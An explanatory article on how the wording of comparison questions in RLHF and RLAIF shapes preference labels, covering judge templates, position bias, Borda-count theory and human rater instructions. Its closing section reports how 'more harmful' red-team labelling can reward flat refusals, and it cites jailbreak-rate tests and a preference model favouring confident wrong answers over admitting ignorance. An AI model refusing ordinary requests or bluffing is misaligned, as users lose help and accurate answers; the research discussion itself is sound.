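# How the Wording of "Better", "More Helpful" and "Less Harmful" Questions Shapes Preference Labels

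## From a comparison question to a training signal

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behaviour from comparisons. A rater, who may be a person or another language model, reads a user's request and two responses, then answers a short question about which response is better, more helpful, or less harmful. Developers collect hundreds of thousands of these answers and train the chat model to write more like the responses raters chose. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people do the rating, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model does.

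Raters learn which qualities to look for from the question, which is usually a sentence or two long. Its wording matters because two responses to the same request can differ in several ways at once. One may be more complete but riskier, and the other safer but less useful. Which one the rater prefers then depends on the qualities they were asked to judge.

The *judgement prompt* is the question and any instructions that come with it. The *criterion* is the quality on which the rater should base the choice. A *generic prompt* gives only a broad criterion, such as "better" or "more helpful", without defining it. A *model judge* is a language model acting as the rater, and a *preference label* is the recorded choice.

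### The pipeline

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised November 2026) divides the basic method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect comparisons and use them to train a *preference model* (also called a reward model), which gives any response a score. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its responses score higher.

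Each comparison starts with a request from a dataset. A model, often the one being trained, writes two responses, and a rater picks one. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) represents the result as a triplet of the request, the preferred response and the other response. Human raters often also record how strongly they prefer a response. Lambert describes five-point and eight-point scales that run from "A is much better" to "B is much better"; the eight-point scale doesn't allow ties. Training commonly keeps only which response the rater preferred.

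The preference model is itself a language model with a small extra layer, which turns its internal state at the end of a response into a single number. During reinforcement learning the chat model writes responses to many requests, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm nudges the chat model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. No rater takes part at this stage. In symbols, the developers look for the chat model $\pi$ that maximises

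$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to request $x$. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of itself from before this stage. Without the penalty, as Lee and colleagues explain, the model can wander into language that scores very well and reads badly.

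Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chat model on the pairs themselves, without a separate preference model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Because it uses the same pairs, it still depends on the question used to label them.

RLAIF changes only the rater, and its attraction is price. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and one from a strong model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. The bias is the bigger concern for question wording. Different people will probably read "better" in different ways, and some of that variation averages out, but a single model judge is likely to lean the same way across the whole dataset.

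### The judge's template and the soft label

The earliest large-scale RLAIF with good documentation comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, kept human labels for helpfulness (135,296 comparisons) and had a language model supply every label for harmlessness (182,831 comparisons). Their model judge received a multiple-choice question laid out like this, with descriptions standing in for the parts that varied:

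```
Consider the following conversation between a human and an assistant:
[the conversation so far, ending with the user's request]
[the principle: one instruction saying how to choose]
Options:
(A) [one response]
(B) [the other response]
The answer is:
```

The *principle* sets the criterion for the comparison, and the rest of the prompt stays fixed. One principle begins "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" and continues with an instruction to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison.

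The template breaks off after "The answer is:" because the judge does not have to write anything. At any point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The developers read off the log-probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)", call them $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$, and normalise:

$$p_A=\frac{e^{\ell_A}}{e^{\ell_A}+e^{\ell_B}}$$

This discards any probability the judge gave to other continuations and makes the two numbers add up to one. The result, $p_A$, is a *soft* label, whereas a *hard* label records only the winner, as 1 or 0. Lee and colleagues compute soft labels the same way from the tokens "1" and "2". *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that human raters can also produce soft labels if several of them judge the same pair and the developers combine their votes.

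Bai and colleagues found that soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. They suspected this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time.

That was in 2022, and according to Lambert, it is now more common for a judge to write out its reasoning before choosing. Bai and colleagues had tried this too, but the written reasoning usually indicated which response was better, so the probability that followed was very close to 0 or 1 and no longer distinguished close calls from easy ones. Their crude fix was to clamp every such label to between 40 and 60 percent, which worked better than clamping to between 20 and 80. To get a real soft label from a reasoning judge, developers have to sample its reasoning several times per pair and pay for each run.

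### From labels to scores

Most preference models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It turns two scores into the probability that one item beats the other:

$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Only the gap between the scores counts. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. For a hard label, with $r_w$ the winner's score and $r_l$ the loser's, the loss that training tries to reduce is

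$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

and for a soft label it is the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}=-p_A\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-p_A)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A).$$

The derivative of the soft-label loss with respect to the gap $r_A-r_B$ is $\sigma(r_A-r_B)-p_A$, which is zero when the gap equals $\log\frac{p_A}{1-p_A}$. For a label from the template above, that value is exactly $\ell_A-\ell_B$, so the gap between the judge's two log-probabilities is the target for the gap between the two scores. One network has to fit all the pairs at once, so the scores are unlikely to match the target exactly for any single pair. A hard label sets no finite target, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

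DPO uses the hard-label loss but replaces the preference model's score with $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, which measures how much training has so far raised the chat model's probability of a response.

None of these formulas includes the question the rater was asked. The probability is conditional only on $x$, the request. If the judgement prompt asked which response was less harmful, $r$ is a harmlessness score, but if it asked which was better, $r$ measures whatever the rater took "better" to mean. The question is *hidden context*, meaning that it affected the choice but is not recorded in the label. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as "judgments made under instructions", which sets them apart from the labels in a mathematical dataset.

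### One pair, three questions

The following example and its numbers are invented. A user asks how to replace a breaker in a home electrical panel. Response A gives full steps. Response B explains that parts of the panel can stay live even when the main switch is off, and advises calling an electrician. The same model judge answers three different questions about this pair.

| Question | Log-probability of A | Log-probability of B | Soft label for A | Hard label | Target score gap (A minus B) |
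|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which response is more helpful? | −0.3 | −1.4 | 0.75 | A | +1.1 |
| Which response is less harmful? | −1.3 | −0.35 | 0.28 | B | −0.95 |
| Which response is better? | −0.7 | −0.8 | 0.52 | A | +0.1 |

For the top row the arithmetic is $e^{-0.3}=0.741$ and $e^{-1.4}=0.247$, and $0.741/(0.741+0.247)=0.75$.

Every row has the same pair of responses, but the training signal reverses when the question changes from "more helpful" to "less harmful". Labels from "more helpful" train the preference model to score full instructions above a referral, so the chat model learns to answer such requests in full. With labels from "less harmful", the chat model learns to send people to a professional.

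With soft labels, "better" gives the preference model almost no training signal here. If the model starts with equal scores for A and B, the derivative above gives a push of 0.25 towards A under "more helpful", 0.22 towards B under "less harmful", and only about 0.02 towards A under "better". Hard labels remove this difference in strength because the 0.52 becomes a 1, so a near-tie counts as much as a clear win. Clamping to 40–60 percent changes the labels to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.52, which keeps the directions but removes most of the difference in strength.

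A label of 0.52 is also hard to interpret. The judge may give it because it weighed usefulness against danger and found them about equal, or because it has no stable reading of "better".

The reversal occurs only when the criteria favor different responses. If one response had been both more useful and safer, it would have been the answer to all three questions.

### Four ways a prompt can vary

The example changes the criterion. Judgement prompts differ in other ways too, and experiments that mix them up are difficult to read.

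Helpfulness and harmlessness are the familiar criteria, but the principles in *Constitutional AI* vary widely even under one heading. One covers toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias, another calls for the more age-appropriate response, and another for the most "thoughtful, respectful and cordial" one. A blunt, accurate answer about drug doses could do well on some of these and badly on others.

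A developer can ask which response is less harmful, or ask which is more harmful and flip the answer. The second form is a *reversed question*. If a perfectly consistent rater gave a label of 0.28 on one form, it would give 0.72 on the other. Models are generally not that consistent. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment on comparative maths problems, which have right answers. Models leaned towards whichever of the words "more", "less" or "equal" appeared in the question, even when the questions were logically equivalent.

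Someone writing a comparison prompt has to choose among near-synonyms. "Better", "preferable" and "higher quality" can seem interchangeable to a writer in a hurry, as can "less harmful", "more harmless" and "safer". It is not always clear whether a change of wording also changes the criterion. For example, two careful people could disagree about whether "more ethical" means the same as "less harmful" or sets a different standard.

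Comparison prompts vary in how much detail they give the judge. Lee and colleagues compared a "Base" introduction, which essentially asks which response is better, with a "Detailed" one that resembles the instructions human raters usually get. A well-known prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which Lambert reprints, lists six things to consider, including relevance and creativity, and tells the judge to ignore length, order and the assistants' names. A *rubric* is more detailed still, with a list of explicit criteria that may apply to only one request. One of Lambert's examples has ten criteria for a question about a museum exhibit, the first being that the response names exactly five artifacts. He dates the growth of rubrics in training to late 2024 and 2025.

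Real prompts tend to differ in several of these ways at once. One principle in *Constitutional AI* asks for the less harmful response and then warns against any that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". It is longer than a bare "which is less harmful?" and adds a second criterion that competes with the first. If the two prompts produce different labels, that comparison alone can't show whether the extra length or the extra criterion caused the difference.

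### Position bias

Labels can also change when the wording stays the same. *Position bias* is a rater's tendency to choose a response because of its position in the prompt. The usual test is to ask the question, swap the two responses and ask again. A judge that picks the same slot both times has contradicted itself, because it chose a different response each time.

Lee and colleagues ran this test on three sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. The largest picked the same slot both times on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. Random choice would give 50%, but when the smallest model picked the same slot twice, it chose the second slot 99% of the time. The largest chose the first slot in 94% of such cases.

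Newer models still have this problem. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that verdicts failed to reverse when the order was swapped on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a small Qwen model and 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used machine-written summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 order-sensitive pairs. It chose the later summary both times on 794 pairs and the earlier one both times on only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 order-sensitive pairs and favored one position much less strongly. None of these judges is among the strongest models of late 2026. The trend across PaLM 2 sizes suggests that stronger models would do better, though the next experiment shows that size does not guarantee this.

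Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of news articles, using the same question throughout and allowing no ties. Swapping the order of the summaries changed the verdict on between 24% of pairs (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model). The researchers also tried placing the article before and after the summaries. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first, in both orders, on 52% of pairs when the article came before the summaries and on 7% when it came after.

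Another of their results bears even more directly on wording. Adding "Equal" as a permitted answer changed a judge's other answers, even though the judge almost never chose it. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "Equal" on one pair out of 1,200, but its rate of disagreement between the two orders rose from 53% to 70%.

Position seems to influence a judge most when it has few other grounds for choosing. The survey on reward modelling reports that the bias is strongest when two responses are close in quality. Zarei and colleagues likewise suggest that judges fall back on position when forced to choose between near-equals, although their evidence is indirect: the pairs on which judges flipped were barely more alike in text than the pairs on which they did not. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a compatible finding that a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge matched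 human labels less often on pairs where the human raters had been unsure.

The standard remedy is to ask twice, with the order swapped, and average the two soft labels. In the invented home-repair example, suppose that being in slot A adds 0.3 to a response's lead in log-probability. In the second pass, the full instructions move to slot B, so they lose that 0.3 and the other response gains it, which reduces their lead by 0.6. The second-pass labels for the full instructions are then 0.62 under "more helpful", 0.18 under "less harmful" and 0.38 under "better". Averaged with the first pass, they are 0.69, 0.23 and 0.45. The winner stays the same under "more helpful" and "less harmful", but under "better" it switches to the other response, because the full instructions' narrow first-pass lead, at 0.52, came entirely from being in slot A.

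Averaging over both orders doubles the number of calls to the judge. It also cannot recover a preference from a judge that always picks the first slot, because every label then ends up close to 0.5. Zarei and colleagues got more consistent verdicts from a more elaborate procedure, in which the judge wrote an analysis for each criterion before comparing and could also answer "Equal". Disagreement between the two orders fell by 44 to 65% relative to judging each criterion without the analysis or the "Equal" option. However, the judges named the same winner in both orders on at most 29% of comparisons and mostly declared a tie. Zarei and colleagues did not test whether those winners match what people would choose.

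Swapping the responses also doesn't correct for other kinds of order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges using a rubric are sensitive to the order in which the prompt lists the criteria. Both passes also ask the judge the same question, so averaging them doesn't remove any effect of the wording from the label.

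## What theory predicts when the question leaves the criterion open

A preference dataset may contain answers to several questions, or answers to one vague question that raters read in several ways. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what ordinary preference training learns from such a mixture. Their term "hidden context" covers the question asked, the rater's identity, facts available to the rater but not to the model, and passing noise in a person's judgement. They point out that raters who interpret the same instructions differently may in effect be labelling for different objectives, so "which is better?" can produce a mixture even when it is the only question asked.

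### The Borda count result

In their model, every response $a$ has a score $u(a,z)$ that depends on a hidden variable $z$, which can stand for the question in the rater's mind, such as "more helpful?" or "less harmful?". For a given $z$, the rater always picks the higher-scoring response and breaks ties with a coin toss. Each comparison gets its own random, unrecorded draw of $z$, so training can only learn $p(a,b)$, the share of labels that favour $a$ over $b$ across all the draws. The proof also assumes unlimited labels, pairs spread evenly over the pool of responses $\mathcal{A}$, and a preference model that can give each response any score.

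The *Borda count* of a response is its average win rate against the pool:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b)$$

The Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, whose eighteenth-century voting rule gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. In a response's Borda count, its comparison with itself counts as half a win. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, the preference model's scores rank the responses in exactly the order of their Borda counts.

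The reason is short. Each pair pushes on a response's score by the difference between the predicted and the actual win rate, and training settles when those pushes cancel:

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_c)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c)$$

The left side is the number of wins that $a$'s score predicts, and the right side is the number $a$ actually got. Against the same opponents, a higher score always predicts more wins, so the response with more wins must have the higher score. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace this identity to Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry's paper. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to raters who are not all answering the same question.

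They also show that a response's Borda count is its percentile rank within the pool for each question, averaged over the mix of questions. Only rank matters, so a response that narrowly beats the next one gets the same credit as one that beats it by a wide margin.

Mixing different readings of the question isn't always harmful. If one response wins under every reading, it gets the higher score whatever the mix, a case that *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats separately. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the learned order matches the order of average scores when hidden context adds only noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every response. Risky requests are unlikely to meet that condition, because scores probably vary far less across readings of "better" for a careful partial answer than for full instructions.

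### A full answer, a partial answer and a refusal

In an invented example, a user makes a borderline request, and the pool contains a full answer F, a cautious partial answer P and a refusal R. In the dataset, 60% of labels answer "which is more helpful?" and 40% answer "which is less harmful?".

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted average (60/40) | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
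| F, full answer | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| P, partial answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| R, refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.43 |

F beats P and P beats R on helpfulness, and the order is reversed on harmlessness. Every pair therefore splits 60 to 40 in favour of the more helpful response. The Borda count for F is $(0.5+0.6+0.6)/3=0.57$. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to these shares gives about 0.27 for F, 0 for P and −0.27 for R, so reinforcement learning would push the chat model towards full answers. The weighted average, however, puts P first by a wide margin.

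The mix of questions alone decides this ranking. Let $q$ be the share of labels that answer the helpfulness question. P's Borda count is 0.5 at every value of $q$, because its gains against R equal its losses against F. F's count is $(0.5+2q)/3$ and R's is $(2.5-2q)/3$. F leads when $q$ is above one half and R leads when it is below, so a change from 51% helpfulness labels to 49% reverses the ranking. P never leads outright, though its weighted average is the highest for every $q$ between 0.1 and 0.9.

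Comparisons also don't record how much better one response is than another. Suppose P scored only 0.1 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. It would still lose to F and beat R on helpfulness, and lose to R and beat F on harmlessness. Every label would stay the same, but P's average would fall from 0.9 to 0.1, the lowest of the three. No algorithm given only the labels could distinguish these two versions of P.

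Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the order of average scores from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. The learned score for mentioning the grants therefore falls, even though leaving them out hurts the minority who need them much more than it helps the majority.

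Later papers reach similar conclusions about the finished chat model. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) proves that training on comparisons alone can produce a significantly suboptimal model, even with unlimited, noise-free comparisons. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) attributes the shortfall to missing information about how to trade one quality difference against another, and argues for asking raters how large the differences are. Picking a single winner can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), three annotators assessed the responses to each of 107 prompts. On 79.4% of the prompts, at least two of them accepted more than one response.

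### When hesitation helps

F's lead depends on raters choosing consistently. In the model in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), each person chooses with some randomness and is more likely to pick the better response when the gap between the two is larger. Suppose the chance of picking the better response is $\sigma(5\times\text{gap})$. A rater who is asked about helpfulness then prefers F to P, a gap of 0.1, only 62% of the time, but prefers P to R, a gap of 0.9, 99% of the time. Across the 60/40 mixture, P now beats F on 62% of labels and R on 74%. The Borda counts become 0.62 for P, 0.49 for F and 0.39 for R, which is the same order as the weighted averages. F regains its lead only if raters pick the better response at a gap of 0.1 more than about seven times in eight.

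Soft labels from a model judge can help P in the same way, as long as the judge's probability rises with the size of the difference. If the judge gives only hard labels, P again cannot lead.

Randomness solves only part of the problem. Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average score and the trained model's average score. With the factor of 5 used above, and no penalty for drifting from the original model, ordinary RLHF has a distortion of at most 6.4. No method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5. With the drift penalty, the possible loss from RLHF grows exponentially as raters become more decisive. These are worst cases, constructed to be hard, and typical losses may be much smaller. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses each person's response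 time to supply the missing information and estimate the average preference of a mixed group.

The ranking also depends on which responses are in the pool. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as a rule that favours broadly acceptable compromises, and P, which came second above, can come first in a larger pool. If the raters are again unwavering and the pool also includes P′, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of P that scores 0.85 on both qualities, P beats P′ under both questions. P's Borda count therefore rises to 0.63, while F's is 0.58. P now leads for any mix between one third and two thirds helpfulness labels. Halpern and colleagues regard this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a particular hazard for language models, which readily produce many versions of the same answer.

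### The experiment on mixed labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their account on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons from Anthropic. Raters had judged about half the pairs for helpfulness and honesty and the other half for harmlessness. The researchers first trained a preference model on the two halves combined, and it handled both. Most requests in the harmlessness half were attempts to elicit harmful behaviour, while those in the helpfulness half were mostly innocent, so the model could infer from the request which standard to apply.

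To fully hide which question each label answered, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset under the opposite objective. For harmlessness, they asked which response was *more* harmful and flipped the answer. GPT-3.5 agreed with the original human rater 63% of the time when both labelled under the same objective.

They then trained preference models based on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. The *jailbreak rate* is the share of pairs on which the preference model scored the harmful response higher. It was 52.4% for the model trained on helpfulness labels, 3.7% for the one trained on harmlessness labels, and 25.1% for the one trained on mixed labels. On ordinary requests, the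 harmlessness model picked the more helpful response 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model and 68.2% for the mixed one.

So the question behind the labels had a very large effect on what the preference model rewarded. The experiment is weaker evidence for the Borda count in particular, since almost any way of blending two objectives would put the mixed model in the middle. A separate simulation with known true scores tested this more directly, and the learned scores followed the Borda count rather than the average. The relabelling also mixed human and GPT-3.5 raters along with the two questions. The failed first attempt shows a practical limit of the theory. If developers ask about harm only on dangerous requests and about help only on ordinary ones, the request reveals which question was asked.

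### A distribution in place of a score

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, *distributional preference learning*, gives each response a range of possible scores. One version outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for a bell curve. Its loss, when response $a$ wins against $b$, is

$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fraction is the gap between the means, measured against the combined spread. If labels for some kind of response conflict, the model can fit them by widening that response's curve. Another version, the categorical one, spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. In both, the spread stands for disagreement between hidden contexts, so it needn't shrink as data accumulates.

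The spread of scores can help detect labels that mix objectives. The researchers computed $r^2$, the share of variation in scores that the response itself accounts for. In the bell-curve version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. In the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because 0.53 was the value for the mixture in the first version and for harmlessness labels alone in the second, a developer would need a comparison dataset to interpret the number.

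It can also make the training cautious. The developer rewards a response for a score near the bottom of its range, here the lowest 1%, instead of its average score. One of the jailbreak prompts asked for a Wikipedia-style article on the tools for cutting down a stop sign. The bell-curve model gave the harmful response a higher mean than the refusal but also a wider spread, so the refusal had the higher score at the lowest 1%.

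Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that separate ranges don't record which scores belong together. In the worked example, F scores high exactly when R scores low, and two independent ranges cannot show that. They concede that this matters little when a model rates single chat responses, and more in tasks with many linked steps. Their method instead keeps a set of scoring functions. It repeatedly shuffles the preference labels and filters the candidate functions through them in that order, so different shuffles favour functions that satisfy different groups of labels. For the cautious setting, they used the lowest 10% of scores across the set.

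| Preference model trained on mixed labels | Jailbreak rate, average score | Jailbreak rate, low score | Helpfulness accuracy, average / low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | – | 68.2% / – |
| Bell curve | 30.5% | 20.3% | 68.4% / 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 13.4% | 66.2% / 66.2% |
| Set of scoring functions | 17.6% | 15.0% | 66.1% / 65.7% |

Both distributional versions do worse than the ordinary model until the developer switches to the low score, so the gain comes from using that cautious score. The worked example shows why. Distributions can reproduce the 60/40 splits exactly, which single scores could not. Suppose F scores 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, R scores 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, and P has a fixed score between 0 and 1. The low score then ranks P first. But a score of 0.1 for P fits the labels as well as 0.9, and P would still rank first if it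 were the poor answer. The low score handles disagreement cautiously, but it does not restore the information that the comparisons discarded. Other methods, such as *MiCRo* (2025), use the request to estimate which of several scoring functions applies.

### Is an open criterion a defect?

The mathematics describes what happens when labels mix different readings of the question. Whether developers should prevent this mixing depends on what they want from raters. The philosopher Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

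Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. OpenAI's researchers took this view of InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected raters based on how well the raters agreed with them. Under extension, leaving "helpful" undefined is a defect because raters have to guess what the designers mean. The designers should define the word, give worked examples and overrule mistakes. Coyne's example of a suitable question is which response best fits company policy.

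Raters can also supply *evidence* about something the designers don't know. If the designers want to know a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, they should name it in the question and ask people with relevant knowledge. If they want to know what a community thinks, they should ask about that directly, such as whether most people would find a response offensive. A 70–30 split then tells the designers how opinion in the community divides, and a majority vote would discard that information. "Helpful" can stay broad under this model, but raters must agree on what they are giving evidence about.

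Under *authority*, raters are entitled to decide. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions bind the designers because of who the raters are. The designers have good reason to leave "helpful" open, because settling its meaning is part of the raters' job. The conditions are demanding, since the raters need to be a random or representative sample of the public and the company has to accept their decisions. Testing the raters for agreement with the designers would defeat the purpose of letting them decide.

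When Anthropic's researchers introduced HH-RLHF in 2022, they defended leaving the meanings of "helpful" and "harmless" open. They chose to "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit", hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Halpern and colleagues argue that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at defining it. A written definition may therefore leave out much of what raters would have noticed. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) draw on law to argue that principles conflict and don't cover every case, so someone always has to exercise judgement, as judges do.

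Coyne classifies the Anthropic approach as evidence, which exposes a difficulty with the approach. A crowd is wise when many people estimate the same thing and their errors cancel. If some raters take "helpful" to mean complete and others take it to mean responsible, they are estimating different things, and the Borda count of their answers may not match what either group meant. Coyne calls this *fragmentation* and suspects that it partly explains why raters disagree so often. That is still a conjecture, although survey researchers have long known that small changes in wording can change people's answers.

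Buyl and colleagues tried to measure how raters use their latitude. They had GPT-4o compare pairs of responses from two safety datasets against 21 principles, one at a time. The principles conflicted on roughly 15 to 20% of pairs. On other pairs, at least one principle favoured a response and none opposed it. More troublingly, the human labels in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF went against that consensus 28.9% of the time.

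Some of that 28.9% probably reflects GPT-4o's errors, or sound reasons that the 21 principles don't cover. GPT-4o contradicted the consensus less than 1% of the time when it acted as the rater, but this compared its choices with its own verdicts. Results from the other dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, suggest that naming a criterion doesn't eliminate contradictions. Where there was a consensus, raters went against it on 14.4% of pairs when giving a general preference, 14.0% when choosing the safer response and 20.0% when choosing the more helpful one. Since the principles cover both safety and helpfulness, a rater who faithfully judges only one will sometimes contradict them.

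Another objection is that a company can say the public decided what "helpful" means while it still picks the raters, answers their queries and discards labels it dislikes. Coyne warns that blame for harmful output may then seem to shift to people who never had real control. Raters can also misuse an open question. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a participant can sometimes gain by misreporting a preference under the Borda count. A vague criterion makes such a label hard to challenge.

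Coyne recommends splitting the task. "Helpful" combines correctness, coherence, complexity and length, and different roles suit different parts: the designers can settle matters of tone, while political controversies call for a representative public. Separate labels at least record which question raters answered, but they do not by themselves put P first. If raters never waver, a helpfulness model would score F, P and R at even intervals, a harmlessness model would do the same in reverse, and a 60/40 sum would again rank them F, P, R. Separate scores do allow a different rule, such as ranking each response by the worse of its two scores, which puts P first. Someone still has to choose that rule, and Coyne accepts that the same three-way question arises about who should.

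The case for leaving the criterion open is weaker when the rater is a model. In *Constitutional AI*, the designers wrote the principles, which Coyne treats as extension, and the judge interpreted the words based on its training. A generic prompt removes most of the designers' guidance, so the labels depend more on the judge's interpretation. One model is neither a representative sample of the public nor a crowd whose errors cancel. The remaining argument for asking it which response is "better" is that it interprets the word well, which a developer would have to test for each judge.

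## What instructions to human raters have done

Anthropic gave the human raters for its HH-RLHF dataset broad criteria and left most of the interpretation to them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the collection process. Workers held text conversations with a language model, which offered two responses at each turn. On the helpfulness task, workers picked the more helpful and honest response. On the other task, called *red-teaming*, they tried to provoke the model into behaving badly and picked the *more harmful* response. On both tasks, the conversation continued from the response they picked.

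The researchers gave workers some guidance but no definitions. Workers on the helpfulness task could open a page of advice with annotated examples. There, the researchers warned against responses with invented facts, made-up websites or needless chatter. They also said that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, so the "more helpful" labels already included some harmlessness. They told red-team workers to make the assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful" things. Partway through the project, they messaged selected workers to suggest that they could also count factual errors about important matters as harmful, so red-team labels from then on could reflect different ideas of harm.

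The advice page included instructions to check facts and be suspicious of web links, but Bai and colleagues found that workers often preferred responses with links that didn't work.

The phrase "helpful and honest" also combined two qualities in one label. The resulting preference model strongly preferred a detailed but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections to an admission of not knowing the answer. Its three most confident mistakes on a separate test set were all of this kind. The labels may not be the cause, because people wrote those test responses and the model was trained only on machine-written ones.

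The researchers hoped to use the wisdom of a crowd, but at one stage about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers chose which workers to keep mainly by writing quality, and did not screen them for agreement. When the researchers later checked about 320 comparisons, they agreed with the workers on about 63%. Because so few people supplied most of the labels, one prolific worker's interpretation of "helpful" could affect thousands of them.

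### How the "more harmful" question could reward refusals

For a single pair, asking which response is more harmful instead of which is less harmful seems to make no difference, since the developer can flip the answer. Bai and colleagues preferred "more harmful" because, in early versions of the experiment, workers who had to provoke bad behaviour and then reward the least harmful response sometimes got confused and made mistakes. The problem with "more harmful" was its effect on the rest of the conversation.

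Suppose a worker asks for help writing a threatening letter to a neighbour. One response drafts a mild threat, and the other declines and asks what the dispute is about. The worker picks the draft as more harmful, and the developers flip the label so that the response that declined is preferred. Asking which response was "less harmful" would have produced the same label. But the conversation continues from the draft, and the worker asks for something nastier, so the next two responses both follow a turn in which the assistant complied. The dataset doesn't include the worker's answer to the question about the dispute, or what a good assistant would have said next.

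Bai and colleagues say that helpfulness conversations became more desirable as they went on, while red-team conversations became less desirable. After the first turn, the red-team data therefore mostly recorded what to avoid and contained little about what a sophisticated response to a harmful request looks like.

The choice of models made the difference larger. In the dataset, 42,000 of the roughly 44,000 red-team comparisons came from the project's earliest and least trained model. The helpfulness data grew to about 118,000 comparisons, 74,000 of them from later systems that produced better responses. Raters thus had many more chances to distinguish good helpful responses from very good ones than to distinguish good refusals from very good ones.

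A flat "I can't answer that" does well under these conditions because it is almost never the more harmful of two responses. To know when to use it, a model only has to recognise a harmful request, which the researchers reasoned is easier to learn than being helpful. They would have preferred a model that explained what was wrong with the request and perhaps tried to talk the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation".

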